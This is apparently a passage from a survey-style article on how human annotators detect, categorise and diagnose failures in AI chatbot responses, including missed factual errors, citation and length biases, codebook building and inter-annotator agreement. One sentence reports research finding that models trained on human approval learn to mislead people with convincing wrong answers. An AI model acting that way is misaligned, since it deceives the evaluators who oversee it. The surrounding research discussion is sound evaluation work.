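In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects the errors people report. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and generated some responses with no such instruction. Crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 responses as before. The researchers then labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

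The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
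| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

In responses generated with no style instruction, the researchers found factual errors nearly five times as often as the crowdworkers did. The ratio was eleven for assertive responses and less than two for cautious ones. The assertive responses were the most accurate of the five groups by the crowdworkers' count, but almost the least accurate by the researchers'.

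The cautious responses probably did contain fewer errors, since Hosking and colleagues noticed that they tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But the researchers' percentages come from small samples. The 300 examples were split across five conditions, with at most about 60 in each, so 24.6% is about 14 responses and 12.5% is about 6. The evidence that crowdworkers missed errors is much stronger than the evidence that assertive text contained more of them.

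Individual crowdworkers may have done better than the table suggests, because Hosking and colleagues used the most common label for each response. One person who looked up a claim and found it false would be outvoted by three who didn't look it up. When most annotators miss an error, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to catch it. If each annotator has a 30% chance of catching a false statement, a majority of three will catch it only 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%.

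Assertive responses also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. It is hard to tell whether assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound confident.

These numbers may not apply to current chat models. The responses came from models available in 2023, and newer ones make different mistakes. Two of the three tasks involved rewriting text that the user supplied, which is not much like a conversation. The researchers who acted as experts also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. If they read assertive text more suspiciously, that would have widened the gap they were looking for. But suspicion alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points, and the results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that people still have trouble with fluent falsehoods.

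Training a model on human approval can make its errors even harder to spot, because the training also rewards wrong answers that convince people, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

### Length, lists, jargon and citations

Like confidence, length could mislead annotators. People often say they prefer long answers, and in most datasets the longer response wins more often. But longer answers also tend to contain more useful information, so this doesn't show that padding a response makes annotators prefer it.

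In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, they should have differed mainly in that feature. Three crowdworkers compared the versions in each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and had to explain their choices.

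The majority of annotators chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Annotators chose the version with more structure, such as lists, in about nine pairs out of ten, much as the reward models did.

In the reward models' training data, by contrast, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. This difference may arise because jargon usually comes with other things people want, such as expertise, or because Bharadwaj and colleagues made the jargon so conspicuous that people reacted against it. Either way, annotators may be tolerating length and jargon in good answers rather than being fooled by them, and a reward model then learns to give higher scores for length and jargon themselves.

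Vagueness may be more serious, because a claim has to be specific before anyone can catch an error in it. The reward models scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges preferred it. But the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions were about their field, language technology. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an ordinary crowdworker would notice that an impressive overview contains hardly any information.

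Many users apparently notice that a response has citations but don't open them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users comparing chat models that can search the web, and users favoured responses with more citations. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations were too, almost as strongly (0.273).

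The finding is only a correlation, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that supported the claims. Length also mattered less, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. People who ask about research papers may be more used to checking references, or may already know some of the papers.

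*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges also penalised responses whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. This mismatch can occur when a model invents a source, and readers can notice it by scrolling down to the list, without opening any links.

### What it costs to find a failure

The simplest explanation for most of these results is that some failures take more work to detect than others. An annotator can recognise a refusal after one sentence, but to find a false statement they have to suspect it, look it up, judge the sources and then do the same for the next claim. A label of "no factual errors" doesn't show whether the annotator did any of this.

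Hosking and colleagues told the checklist group to check facts using Google or Wikipedia, but the annotators probably looked up few. They were paid £0.60 per pair of responses, a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent under three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both responses, answer up to 20 yes/no questions, give overall scores and check every fact. Ghafouri and colleagues also list time pressure as a reason annotators rely on superficial features.

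Some facts take far longer than three minutes to check, and a single claim in a long research report can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in such reports, which AI systems had written in answer to the specialists' own questions. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, even though they knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests.

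The researchers had inserted errors into four out of five of the hidden claims. Even if the specialists mislabelled every sound claim, they must also have mislabelled almost a quarter of the faulty ones. AI agents later disputed the labels and supplied evidence, which the specialists reviewed, and over four rounds the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. They seem to have known enough to judge the evidence but to have lacked the time to find it all themselves.

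An invented fact can be particularly hard to check. If a response gives the wrong year for a famous battle, an annotator can find the right one with a single search. But if it invents a federal law requiring siblings to repay each other within twelve months, the annotator is unlikely to find a web page stating that no such law exists. They have to search, find nothing, and decide when to stop. Someone who knows the law well could reject the claim at once, so the difficulty depends on the annotator as well as on the claim.

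Annotators miss errors even when they don't have to search for the evidence. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined summaries that earlier annotators had compared with their source texts. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had judged consistent with their sources, 128 contained at least one error.

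Many of the errors were small, plausible details. One summary of a darts final gave a player's nationality, which was not in the source. The earlier annotator missed this but caught another unsupported detail in the same sentence. That annotator's job was to help correct summaries, not to list every error, so some of the 504 extra errors are not really oversights. This explanation applies less well to the 128 summaries that wrongly passed.

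Repetition is an even clearer example of annotators missing a visible failure. In Hosking and colleagues' complex responses, crowdworkers reported repetition 3.2% of the time and the researchers 15.2%. To notice it, a reader has to remember what the response said several paragraphs earlier, which is harder when the language is dense. Whether annotators catch a failure depends on how much effort it takes to find, and visibility is only part of that.

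Annotators also leave parts of responses unread. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses, so that 300 crowdworkers had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The crowdworkers skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected, and often chose before they had finished reading. The interface slowed them down, which may have encouraged skipping. But the responses averaged only about 140 words, so an error in the last paragraph of a long answer presumably has a good chance of going unread.

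Agreement between annotators didn't indicate how much they had read. Those who agreed had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. One would expect this if annotators tend to skip the same final lines, since they can't disagree about an error that none of them read.

Careless checking can also produce false alarms. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 highlights that crowdworkers had made to mark errors in texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Developers who worry only about missed errors could therefore train a model to avoid things that were fine.

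### Failures that leave nothing to find

An omission, unlike a false statement, gives the annotator no words to search for. To notice it, they need an idea of what a complete answer would contain, and they may have to work that out themselves.

Some omissions are easier to find than others. An annotator can notice that the loan answer leaves out the rent by comparing the answer with the request, but only if they remember the request or reread it. De Langis and colleagues found that people returned to the prompt in only about a quarter of cases. They were more likely to reread the response they ended up choosing. Not rereading the prompt hardly matters for a four-sentence reply, but it matters more if the user mentioned her rent in the second of ten paragraphs.

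Noticing other omissions takes outside knowledge. For the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact labelled chatbots' answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Several chatbots gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. Each sentence in such an answer could be true of England, so a reader in London might find nothing wrong with it, even though someone in Edinburgh who followed it could break the rules or miss out on something they were entitled to.

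Full Fact's staff had benchmark answers to compare the responses with, so they didn't have to work out from scratch which caveats each response should include. Most annotators have no such answers. Hosking and colleagues' data can't show how many omissions the crowdworkers overlooked, because the checklist had no question about missing content.

It is also harder to say when an omission is a failure, because every response leaves out nearly everything that could be said on the subject. Two annotators might both notice that the loan answer never suggests lending a smaller sum, but one might call this a serious gap while the other considers the suggestion optional, because they disagree about what the user needed.

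## How do annotators work out what kind of failure it was?

After noticing a problem in a response, annotators can describe the failure at three levels. The symptom is what a reader can see in the text, such as a sentence that contradicts the user. The category is the kind of failure, such as a contradiction. The cause is what went wrong in the system that produced the response.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys et al., 2026) describes a scientist who asked a chatbot about a paper the scientist had written. The chatbot replied that the paper gave no specific numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8. An annotator could reasonably categorize the symptom as an "incorrect answer", but the cause is harder to identify. This chatbot searches the paper for relevant passages and passes them to a language model. The search may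 have missed the table, or the model may have received it and failed to use it, and the reply could look the same either way.

Someone correcting the response needs to know only the symptom, but a developer needs to know the category to count how often this kind of failure happens, and have some idea of the cause to prevent it.

### Building a codebook

Annotators can only count failures by category if they all use the same categories, so researchers write a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. Researchers often start from comments that annotators write in their own words. For example, three annotators might read the loan answer from the first section and write "forgets the rent", "ignores her situation" and "could leave her unable to pay her landlord".

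Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected comments like these from two scientists on their team, who wrote 68 questions about their own papers and gave feedback on the chatbot's answers. The scientists and the chatbot's developer then condensed the feedback into short labels. Of the 49 labels, 20 were shared, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the developer. For example, the developer recorded that an answer about testing a set of microphones lacked detail and crucial information. The scientist also recorded an error in the sequence of tests, which the developer had missed. The contents of a codebook therefore depend on whose comments the researchers start with.

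Annotators then group the labels. In the loan example, the first two comments belong together under a name like "ignores stated facts". The third describes a consequence of the failure, so it needs no separate category. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped the label "misleading" for this reason, since many kinds of error can mislead a reader. After three two-hour meetings, they had sorted the rest into 20 error patterns under seven headings: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis across papers, formatting problems and system failures.

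Each category then needs a definition that separates it from similar ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish a "chronological gap", where the answer leaves an event out of a timeline, from "chronological confusion", where it puts events in the wrong order. The definition of "ignores stated facts" might cover responses that give advice without dealing with a fact in the request that should have affected it. It should also exclude cases where the user never mentioned the fact.

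The codebook must also specify what annotators do when several categories fit. Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied every category that fit. If annotators may choose only one, they need an order of priority, or they will label responses differently even when they understand them the same way.

Annotators test the definitions by applying them independently to the same responses. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that teachers had set up with written instructions. Two of the researchers labelled 45 conversations using 29 categories, and their kappa was 0.71. That figure pools all the categories, and some are much more common than others. Two people who knew only which categories were common would score above zero, so 0.71 probably overstates how well the researchers agreed within a typical category.

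The annotators then discuss their disagreements. One may have missed something, the definition may be unclear, or the codebook may lack a category. If one annotator labels the loan answer "ignores stated facts" and another labels it "bad advice", both may be referring to the same problem with the rent. They could keep "bad advice" only for advice that would be poor even if the user had never stated the ignored fact.

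Finally, the researchers revise the codebook and ideally test it on new responses. Liu and colleagues gave their revised codebook to an LLM judge, whose labels matched the agreed human labels with a kappa of 0.85. But they tested the judge on the same 45 conversations that had prompted the revisions, so it might do less well on others.

### Categories from theory and categories from data

Researchers can also take categories from an existing theory. In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) combined the two approaches for an early Japanese chatbot. They collected 1,146 conversations and asked annotators which of the chatbot's utterances made the conversation hard to continue. For some conversations, the annotators also had to explain their decisions.

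The researchers sorted the failures into four levels by what a reader must consider to recognise them: the utterance alone, the user's last message, the wider conversation or the world outside it. Many comments were complaints that the chatbot was uncooperative, so the researchers took some of their 16 subcategories from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in a conversation should say enough but not too much, be truthful, stay relevant and be clear. When a user said "I'm into video games lately", the chatbot asked, "Do you stay away from video games?" The researchers classed replies like this as violations of Grice's maxim about truth.

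Grice was describing people, and chatbots can fail in ways that people rarely do. In *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (2021), Higashinaka and three colleagues argued that theories of human conversation often fit chatbot errors poorly. But a list of error types built from data covers only the systems that supplied the data. The researchers merged a theory-driven list with a data-driven one, and annotators agreed with each other more when using the merged list than when using the earlier ones.

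*EduWild* shows how much a list of failures based on theory can miss. Liu and colleagues took 27 of their 29 categories from earlier research on teaching, chatbots and safety, and added the other two after reading the conversations. One of those two, skipping a step that the teacher's instructions required, was the most common failure. The LLM judge found it in 53.8% of 900 conversations, compared with 10.1% for incorrect content. The exact rates depend on the judge, but the gap is large enough that the order is probably right.

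Like other data-driven lists, the scientists' list is limited by its examples, which all came from a single system built around Mixtral, a small open model. When ten more scientists tested the system, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had to add three kinds of invented content to the list, including made-up equations.

The comments from these ten scientists fell under the same seven headings as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues take this as support for their list, but the support is fairly weak because the same team sorted the new comments with the list already in mind.

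### What people notice when they have a list

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also tested whether the list helped people find failures. Each of the ten scientists wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, then commented aloud on the chatbot's answers while reading them for the first time. Afterward, they went through 34 questions based on the list, such as whether the answer contained invented citations.

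Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that the chatbot had misinterpreted something in a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, and that was by chance, because the chatbot had got the scientist's own name wrong. According to the study's table, eight found such details with the list, though its text names only five.

Even five is a big improvement, because these people knew the papers better than anyone. They seem to have missed the citations because they didn't think to check them. The list added little for most other failures. It led nobody to find a new misinterpretation, since they had all found some already.

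The list may not account for all of the improvement. Every scientist had already read the answers once before using it, and no comparison group read them twice without a list. But a second reading alone seems unlikely to explain why citations improved so much more than anything else. The 34 questions tired the scientists, so a shorter list of things people tend to overlook might work better.

The study left system failures out of the 34 questions because identifying them requires knowing how language models work. For example, a scientist can know that a table exists but not whether the search found it.

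### Does agreement fall with depth?

Annotators have to infer more at each deeper level of diagnosis, and there is fairly good evidence that they agree less when they reach causes. But once someone has found a failure, people can agree about its category as well as they agree about whether a response failed at all.

For the Japanese chatbot, annotators had low agreement on whether an utterance disrupted the conversation, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.28. Three annotators then classified 580 of the problem utterances. Their kappa was 0.40 for the four levels and 0.24 for the 16 subcategories.

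The annotators who classified the utterances knew that someone had already flagged each one and could use the earlier comments as hints, so the rise from 0.28 to 0.40 doesn't show that classifying failures is easier than detecting them. The fall from 0.40 to 0.24 is more informative because the same people labelled the same utterances. More than half of their disagreements about the level were over whether a fault concerned the user's last message or the wider conversation, which are hard to separate.

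Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, found higher agreement. They studied AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and then report back. Five annotators read 300 of these reports, seeing only what the person who requested the work would have seen. They decided whether each report was usable, marked any passages that stopped them from using it, and said whether each passage lacked a definition, referred to something unknown or left out necessary background.

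Annotators agreed on whether a reply was usable with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, and the majority judged 191 of the 300 replies unusable. When annotators failed a reply, they marked an average of 2.1 passages. One agent's reply, for instance, cited "R07", a paper's number in an index that the agent had searched but the reader had never seen.

Two annotators also sorted 100 gaps in replies into four categories: references to material the reader hadn't seen, labels the agent had made up, unexplained technical terms and missing background. Their kappa was 0.68, slightly higher than for usability. But a language model had already located each gap, so the annotators didn't have to find the failure. The model had also written a question about each gap, such as which paper "R07" referred to, which made the category easier to see.

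Annotators find it harder to agree when the categories describe what went wrong in a model's reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) divides wrong answers to medical questions into three kinds. In a "knowledge deficit", the model has a fact wrong. In a "reasoning chain break", the model has the facts right but its logic is wrong. In "overthinking", the model usually answers the question correctly but got it wrong this time after a long chain of reasoning.

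Two fourth-year clinical students labelled 500 answers for three kinds of failure, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. They agreed 94% of the time on overthinking, so most of their disagreements were about whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly.

Suppose a model writes, "The patient has kidney disease, so ibuprofen is a good choice." Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The model may not have learned this, or it may have learned it but failed to apply it here. A clinician can be certain that the advice is wrong and still have to guess which of these caused the error.

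Overthinking is easier to agree on because its definition is mostly a count. The model has to answer correctly in at least 60% of repeated attempts, so a single answer isn't enough to identify overthinking. The wrong answer must also be longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), but over 99% of wrong answers were. In practice, the label means "usually right, but wrong this time", and it doesn't show that thinking for too long caused the mistake. Liu acknowledges this, but a developer who saw only the label might conclude that the model should think less.

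Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used labels that are even closer to causes, for models that answer questions from source documents. The labels record whether a model failed to find the relevant passages, chose the wrong ones, combined them badly or turned the right passages into a wrong answer. Two separate labels cover successes and answers in an unreadable format.

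Automatic rules assigned the labels, and human annotators then checked a sample. The annotators agreed moderately well with each other, but agreement between the rule-assigned labels and the final human labels was substantially lower. Xia therefore uses the labels only to describe broad patterns, not to explain individual answers.

Shared mistakes are also harder to catch when annotators label the cause of a failure. If two annotators mark the same sentence as a contradiction, anyone can reread it and check. But if they both say that the model lacked knowledge, they may have made the same guess, which no one can check by rereading the response.

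### Testing for causes

Instead of guessing, researchers can examine records that annotators usually don't see. Jiang and colleagues searched the agents' logs for the first appearance of 198 labels the agents had made up. In 53% of cases, the label first appeared in a file the agent had written, in its notes from an earlier session, or in a command to one of its tools. This suggests that agents often use their private working vocabulary in reports to people who have never seen it.

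Researchers can also test a possible cause by changing it and seeing whether the failure goes away. Jiang and colleagues told agents what the reader had seen, in case not realising this was causing the failures. The failure rate barely changed, from 52% to 50%. It fell to 43% when the researchers also said what a reply must contain, including an answer to the latest message and a definition of every unfamiliar name. So the agents could do better, and not knowing what the reader had seen was probably not the main problem. The experiment doesn't show which requirements helped, because the agents received them all together.

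Xia had each model answer the same questions four times: with no source, with a long text containing the answer, with passages chosen by a search program, and with only the passages needed. The table gives the scores for one of them, Qwen3-14B, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers.

| Questions | No source | Full text | Search results | Only the passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
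| Synthetic test | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages) | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |

To compare the two tests, one can calculate how much of the possible improvement the model achieved:

share recovered = (score − score with no source) / (score with only the passages needed − score with no source)

On the synthetic test, the model recovered about 52% with the full text and nearly 100% with the search results. It could use the facts but had trouble finding them in a long text. On HotpotQA, it recovered 79% with the full text but only 52% with the search results, probably because the search left out some of the facts. A developer should improve the model's reading of long texts in the first case and the search in the second. An annotator who saw only the wrong answers might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

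Each row summarises 200 questions, so it shows which problem is common but not what happened in any particular answer. Experiments can also fail to find a remedy. Liu tried 29 ways of adjusting a medical model's internal activity to correct overthinking, and none made a clear improvement. The adjustments may have been the wrong kind, or overthinking may not have a single cause that a developer can fix.

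### What the transcript leaves out

Annotators can read a whole conversation and still lack information about the user. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect some of this information, which they describe in *MonitrLLM*. For two weeks, university students used the extension to submit ChatGPT conversations, along with a rating from 1 to 5 and notes on what they had wanted and how each conversation went.

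Two researchers read each student's note before the transcript. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that the goal had not been met. Of the 194 conversations, 45 (23%) failed. The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general.

The transcript may not show what the user is trying to do. One student complained that a piece of writing "still sounded very AI". This might not matter to someone who needed a rough summary, but it could make the response useless to someone who had to send the text under their own name. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose can't tell whether the style is a failure or how serious it is.

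The transcript also doesn't show everything the user already knows. Another student found that some of the section numbers in a response came from an older edition of a book. An annotator without the book would probably have missed this. In a conversation with 16 follow-up messages, a student gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, including some citations. Ojewale and colleagues found no sign of this problem in the transcript.

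A user's knowledge also affects whether something is a failure at all. One of the agents' replies mentioned "CUPED", a statistical method for making experiments more precise, without explaining it. A statistician may need no explanation, so Jiang and colleagues had to assume a certain kind of reader to decide which terms needed one.

Transcripts also omit what happens after the conversation. One student stopped because further troubleshooting was too much work, and another switched to a different programming language. If a transcript ends without explanation, the user may have given up or got what they needed. *EduWild* has a category for students who abandon a conversation, but annotators often have to infer this from the lack of further messages.

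The number of messages is a clue to whether a conversation failed. In *MonitrLLM*, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those without. But most conversations with follow-ups still succeeded, so length is a poor guide to any particular one.

Even with both the student's note and the transcript, the researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong in 11 of the 45 failures, though they knew that the student was dissatisfied. The notes also leave out any failures that the students didn't notice.

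### The loan answer at three depths

The loan answer has three separate failures, each with its own possible causes.

| Symptom | Category | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends lending the $5,000 without mentioning the rent | Ignores stated facts | The model lost track of the rent, or gave it too little weight |
| "under federal law … twelve months" | Invented fact | The model didn't know the law and made something up, or a search tool gave it a bad source |
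| "It says a lot about you …" | Flattery | Training rewarded praise, or the developer's hidden instructions asked for a warm tone |

The causes in the last column are only guesses until someone tests them.

To find out why the answer ignored the rent, a developer could ask the model the same question ten times. If eight of the answers take the rent into account, the model can usually handle the request and this answer was an unlucky sample. If hardly any do, the developer could move the mention of the rent to the end of the request. If the advice then improves, the model had probably been failing to use that detail when it appeared earlier.

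To find out why the model got the law wrong, the developer should first check the logs to see whether it ran a search. If it didn't, they could ask it separately whether siblings have to repay loans within a year. If the model correctly answers no, it had the knowledge but didn't use it in the original answer. If it repeats the invented rule, it probably lacks the knowledge, and connecting it to a reliable legal source might help.

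To investigate the flattery, the developer can remove any instruction to be warm and ask again. If the praise remains, training is a more likely cause, but confirming this would require comparing the model before and after the training that rewarded responses people liked.

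## How reliable are judgements of failures in creative writing?

Professional writers agree moderately well on where a piece of creative writing is weak, but poorly on what to call the weakness. Their agreement on how bad it is depends largely on the scoring instructions.

The most detailed evidence comes from LAMP, a collection of model-written paragraphs that professional writers corrected. To build it, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 2025) took paragraphs from published work, mostly New Yorker fiction, and had a language model turn each one into an instruction, such as a request to describe a city at sunset. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 then wrote about 200 words for each instruction.

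These models date from 2024, so the mix of faults has probably changed since. The level of agreement between writers is less likely to have changed, although newer models may make subtler mistakes that are harder to agree on.

### Fifty complaints become seven categories

Eight writers from American master's programmes in creative writing edited 25 paragraphs each and described every fault in their own words. They made roughly 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels. Two of the researchers independently grouped the labels into categories, then settled their differences by discussion. For example, they put one writer's "show don't tell" with another's "unnecessary because implied". They kept a category only if at least four of the writers had used one of its labels.

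| Category | What it covers | Example from a model's paragraph | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused or overused words, unclear pronouns, too much passive voice | "the sky seemed to hover" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences, missing transitions, too many thoughts in one sentence | A single long sentence about a friend getting drunk | 20% |
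| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Repeating something, or spelling out what readers can infer | An expressway that is "a concrete behemoth" as well as casting long shadows | 18% |
| Cliché | Phrases and ideas that have lost their effect through overuse | Loneliness that settles "like a heavy blanket" | 17% |
| Purple prose | Elaborate language that draws attention to itself and slows the story | "a residue of weary resilience" | These three together: 17% |
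| Lack of specificity and detail | General statements where a reader needs a scene, a detail or a voice | A doctor's "fall from grace", with nothing about the doctor | |
| Tense inconsistency | Shifting between past and present by accident | "began to drift", which a writer changed to "drifted" | |

Eighteen writers, including three of the original eight, then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs. They chose "other" for only ten of their 8,035 edits, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as a sign that the list is complete. But picking a listed category is easier than inventing one, so the writers may have put some faults in the nearest category even when it fit poorly. One of the "other" labels was "mixed metaphors", which the researchers had already put under purple prose.

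The categories reflect a particular kind of literary training. One writer called phrases like "seemed to amplify" inelegant but not technically wrong, and objected to them as "something many writing teachers have told me to avoid". Writers who had similar teachers may agree partly for that reason. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that readers without literary training often judge AI stories differently. Still, some of the faults are more than a matter of taste, because the models were also breaking the researchers' instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to rely on subtext.

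### Where the text is weak

The researchers had three writers edit the same 50 paragraphs to test whether writers object to the same passages. Writer A made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, Writer B 6.0 and Writer C 6.3. Their span precision was 0.57, which means that, on average, 57% of the text one writer marked was also marked by another.

Some of this overlap is due to chance. Suppose two writers each mark eight ten-word stretches of a 205-word paragraph, or 39% of the words. If both chose at random, 39% of one writer's marks would overlap with the other's. The exact figure depends on how long the real edits were, but 0.57 is probably only moderately better than chance.

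The writers also differed in how much they edited. Even if each of B's six edits matched one of A's, more than a third of A's 9.4 edits would have no match. A may have agreed with B about the worst passages and then gone on to edit passages with milder problems. The instructions set no limit on edits, so the data can't separate a difference in taste from a difference in thoroughness. Asking each writer to mark only the three weakest passages would help distinguish the two.

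It may not matter much if writers choose different passages to fix. In another part of the study, a language model rewrote passages that either a writer or a model had marked. Writers then ranked each revised paragraph against the original and a version edited by a professional. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), the revisions had an average rank of 1.99 whether a writer or a model had marked the passages. The comparison is rough because the two averages came from separate sets of 100 ranking tasks, but it suggests that most of these paragraphs had several reasonable places to improve.

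Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, made the task easier by highlighting the expressions in advance. Twenty-six professional writers read 50 passages of New Yorker fiction and 50 by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, with three writers for each passage. They judged whether each highlighted expression made sense in context, and their agreement was 0.72, measured by free-marginal kappa.

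The researchers used free-marginal kappa instead of ordinary kappa because the writers rejected few expressions. But free-marginal kappa is calculated as if two people choosing between two labels would agree by chance half the time, however rare one of the labels is. A value of 0.72 therefore means raw agreement of 86%, mostly on expressions that nobody rejected.

The study's other figures give a better idea of how often the writers objected to the same thing. At least one of the three writers rejected 722 of the 2,783 expressions, or 26%. Pairs of writers disagreed 14% of the time. When three writers split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the writers split on about 21% of expressions. All three therefore rejected about 5%, which is only about one in five of the expressions that any writer rejected.

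Saakyan and colleagues also had writers judge ten passages by newer models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers still found expressions that didn't work, such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", though another reader might enjoy that line. They also rejected some phrases from the New Yorker stories, although the magazine's editors had presumably approved them.

### One riddle, two diagnoses

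In one of LAMP's shared paragraphs, all three writers objected to the description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but they didn't all give the same reason.

| Writer | Category | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cliché | "The numbers stared back" |
| B | Cliché | "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height" |
| C | Redundant exposition | Deleted the phrase |

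Chakrabarty and colleagues consider both categories correct, and they are probably right. The phrase is a cliché if too many other writers have compared something puzzling to a riddle, and it is redundant if readers of this paragraph can already tell that the numbers are puzzling. Both can be true, but the form allowed only one category per edit. If it had allowed two, C might have ticked "cliché" as well.

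Comparing the edits changes which annotators seem to agree. A and B chose the same category, but A removed the comparison while B wrote a new image. A and C chose different categories, but both thought the sentence was better without the riddle. A developer deciding what to do about the phrase would learn more from the edits than from the categories. This affects later research that reuses LAMP, because *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a reward model on the edits, whereas *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) relies on the categories for some of its data.

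Other labels look like plain mistakes. In the study's example of tense inconsistency, a writer changed "began to drift" to "drifted", but both are in the past tense, like the sentence before. The edit resembles the study's example of awkward phrasing, where "seemed to hover" was changed to "hovered".

Researchers could distinguish mistakes from cases where two different labels both apply by having the writers review their own and each other's labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with explanations. If C accepts A's label of "cliché" and A accepts C's label of "redundant exposition", their different labels don't reflect a real disagreement.

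Across the 50 shared paragraphs, precision fell from 0.57 to 0.23 when the category had to match as well as the marked text. The ratio suggests that writers chose the same category for about 40% of the text they had both marked, compared with about 20% expected by chance given how common each category is. Agreement was much weaker than Jiang and colleagues found when two annotators sorted gaps in AI agents' replies, perhaps because an undefined label and missing background are easier to tell apart than a cliché and purple prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that clichés and purple prose overlap, since an ornate phrase can also be worn out.

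### How bad is it?

The 18 writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7, and another's was 2. These two mostly scored different paragraphs, but one scored 123 paragraphs and the other scored 67, so the five-point gap is unlikely to be due to one of them getting better paragraphs by chance.

To compare the scores, the researchers converted them to z-scores:

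*z* = (score − the writer's average score) / the standard deviation of the writer's scores

Suppose a lenient writer gives an average score of 7, a harsh one gives an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An 8 from the lenient writer and a 3 from the harsh one both become *z* = 1, meaning one standard deviation above that writer's average. The researchers then converted the results back to a scale from 1 to 10.

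This makes it fairer to compare models that different writers scored. The three models' adjusted scores were about equal, averaging 5.0 to 5.2 for non-fiction and about 4.5 for fiction. But the adjustment also discards any information about whether the writing was good enough. The harsh writer may believe that hardly any of these paragraphs deserved publication, but after the adjustment that writer's average paragraph looks as good as anyone else's.

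The adjusted scores also suggest which faults matter most to writers. Paragraphs with a score of 2 received 10.2 edits on average, and those with a score of 10 received 2.4. Edits for clichés and awkward phrasing became rarer as scores rose, but edits for redundant exposition and missing detail were almost as common in high-scoring paragraphs as in low-scoring ones. A label for redundant exposition therefore seems to be weak evidence that a paragraph is bad.

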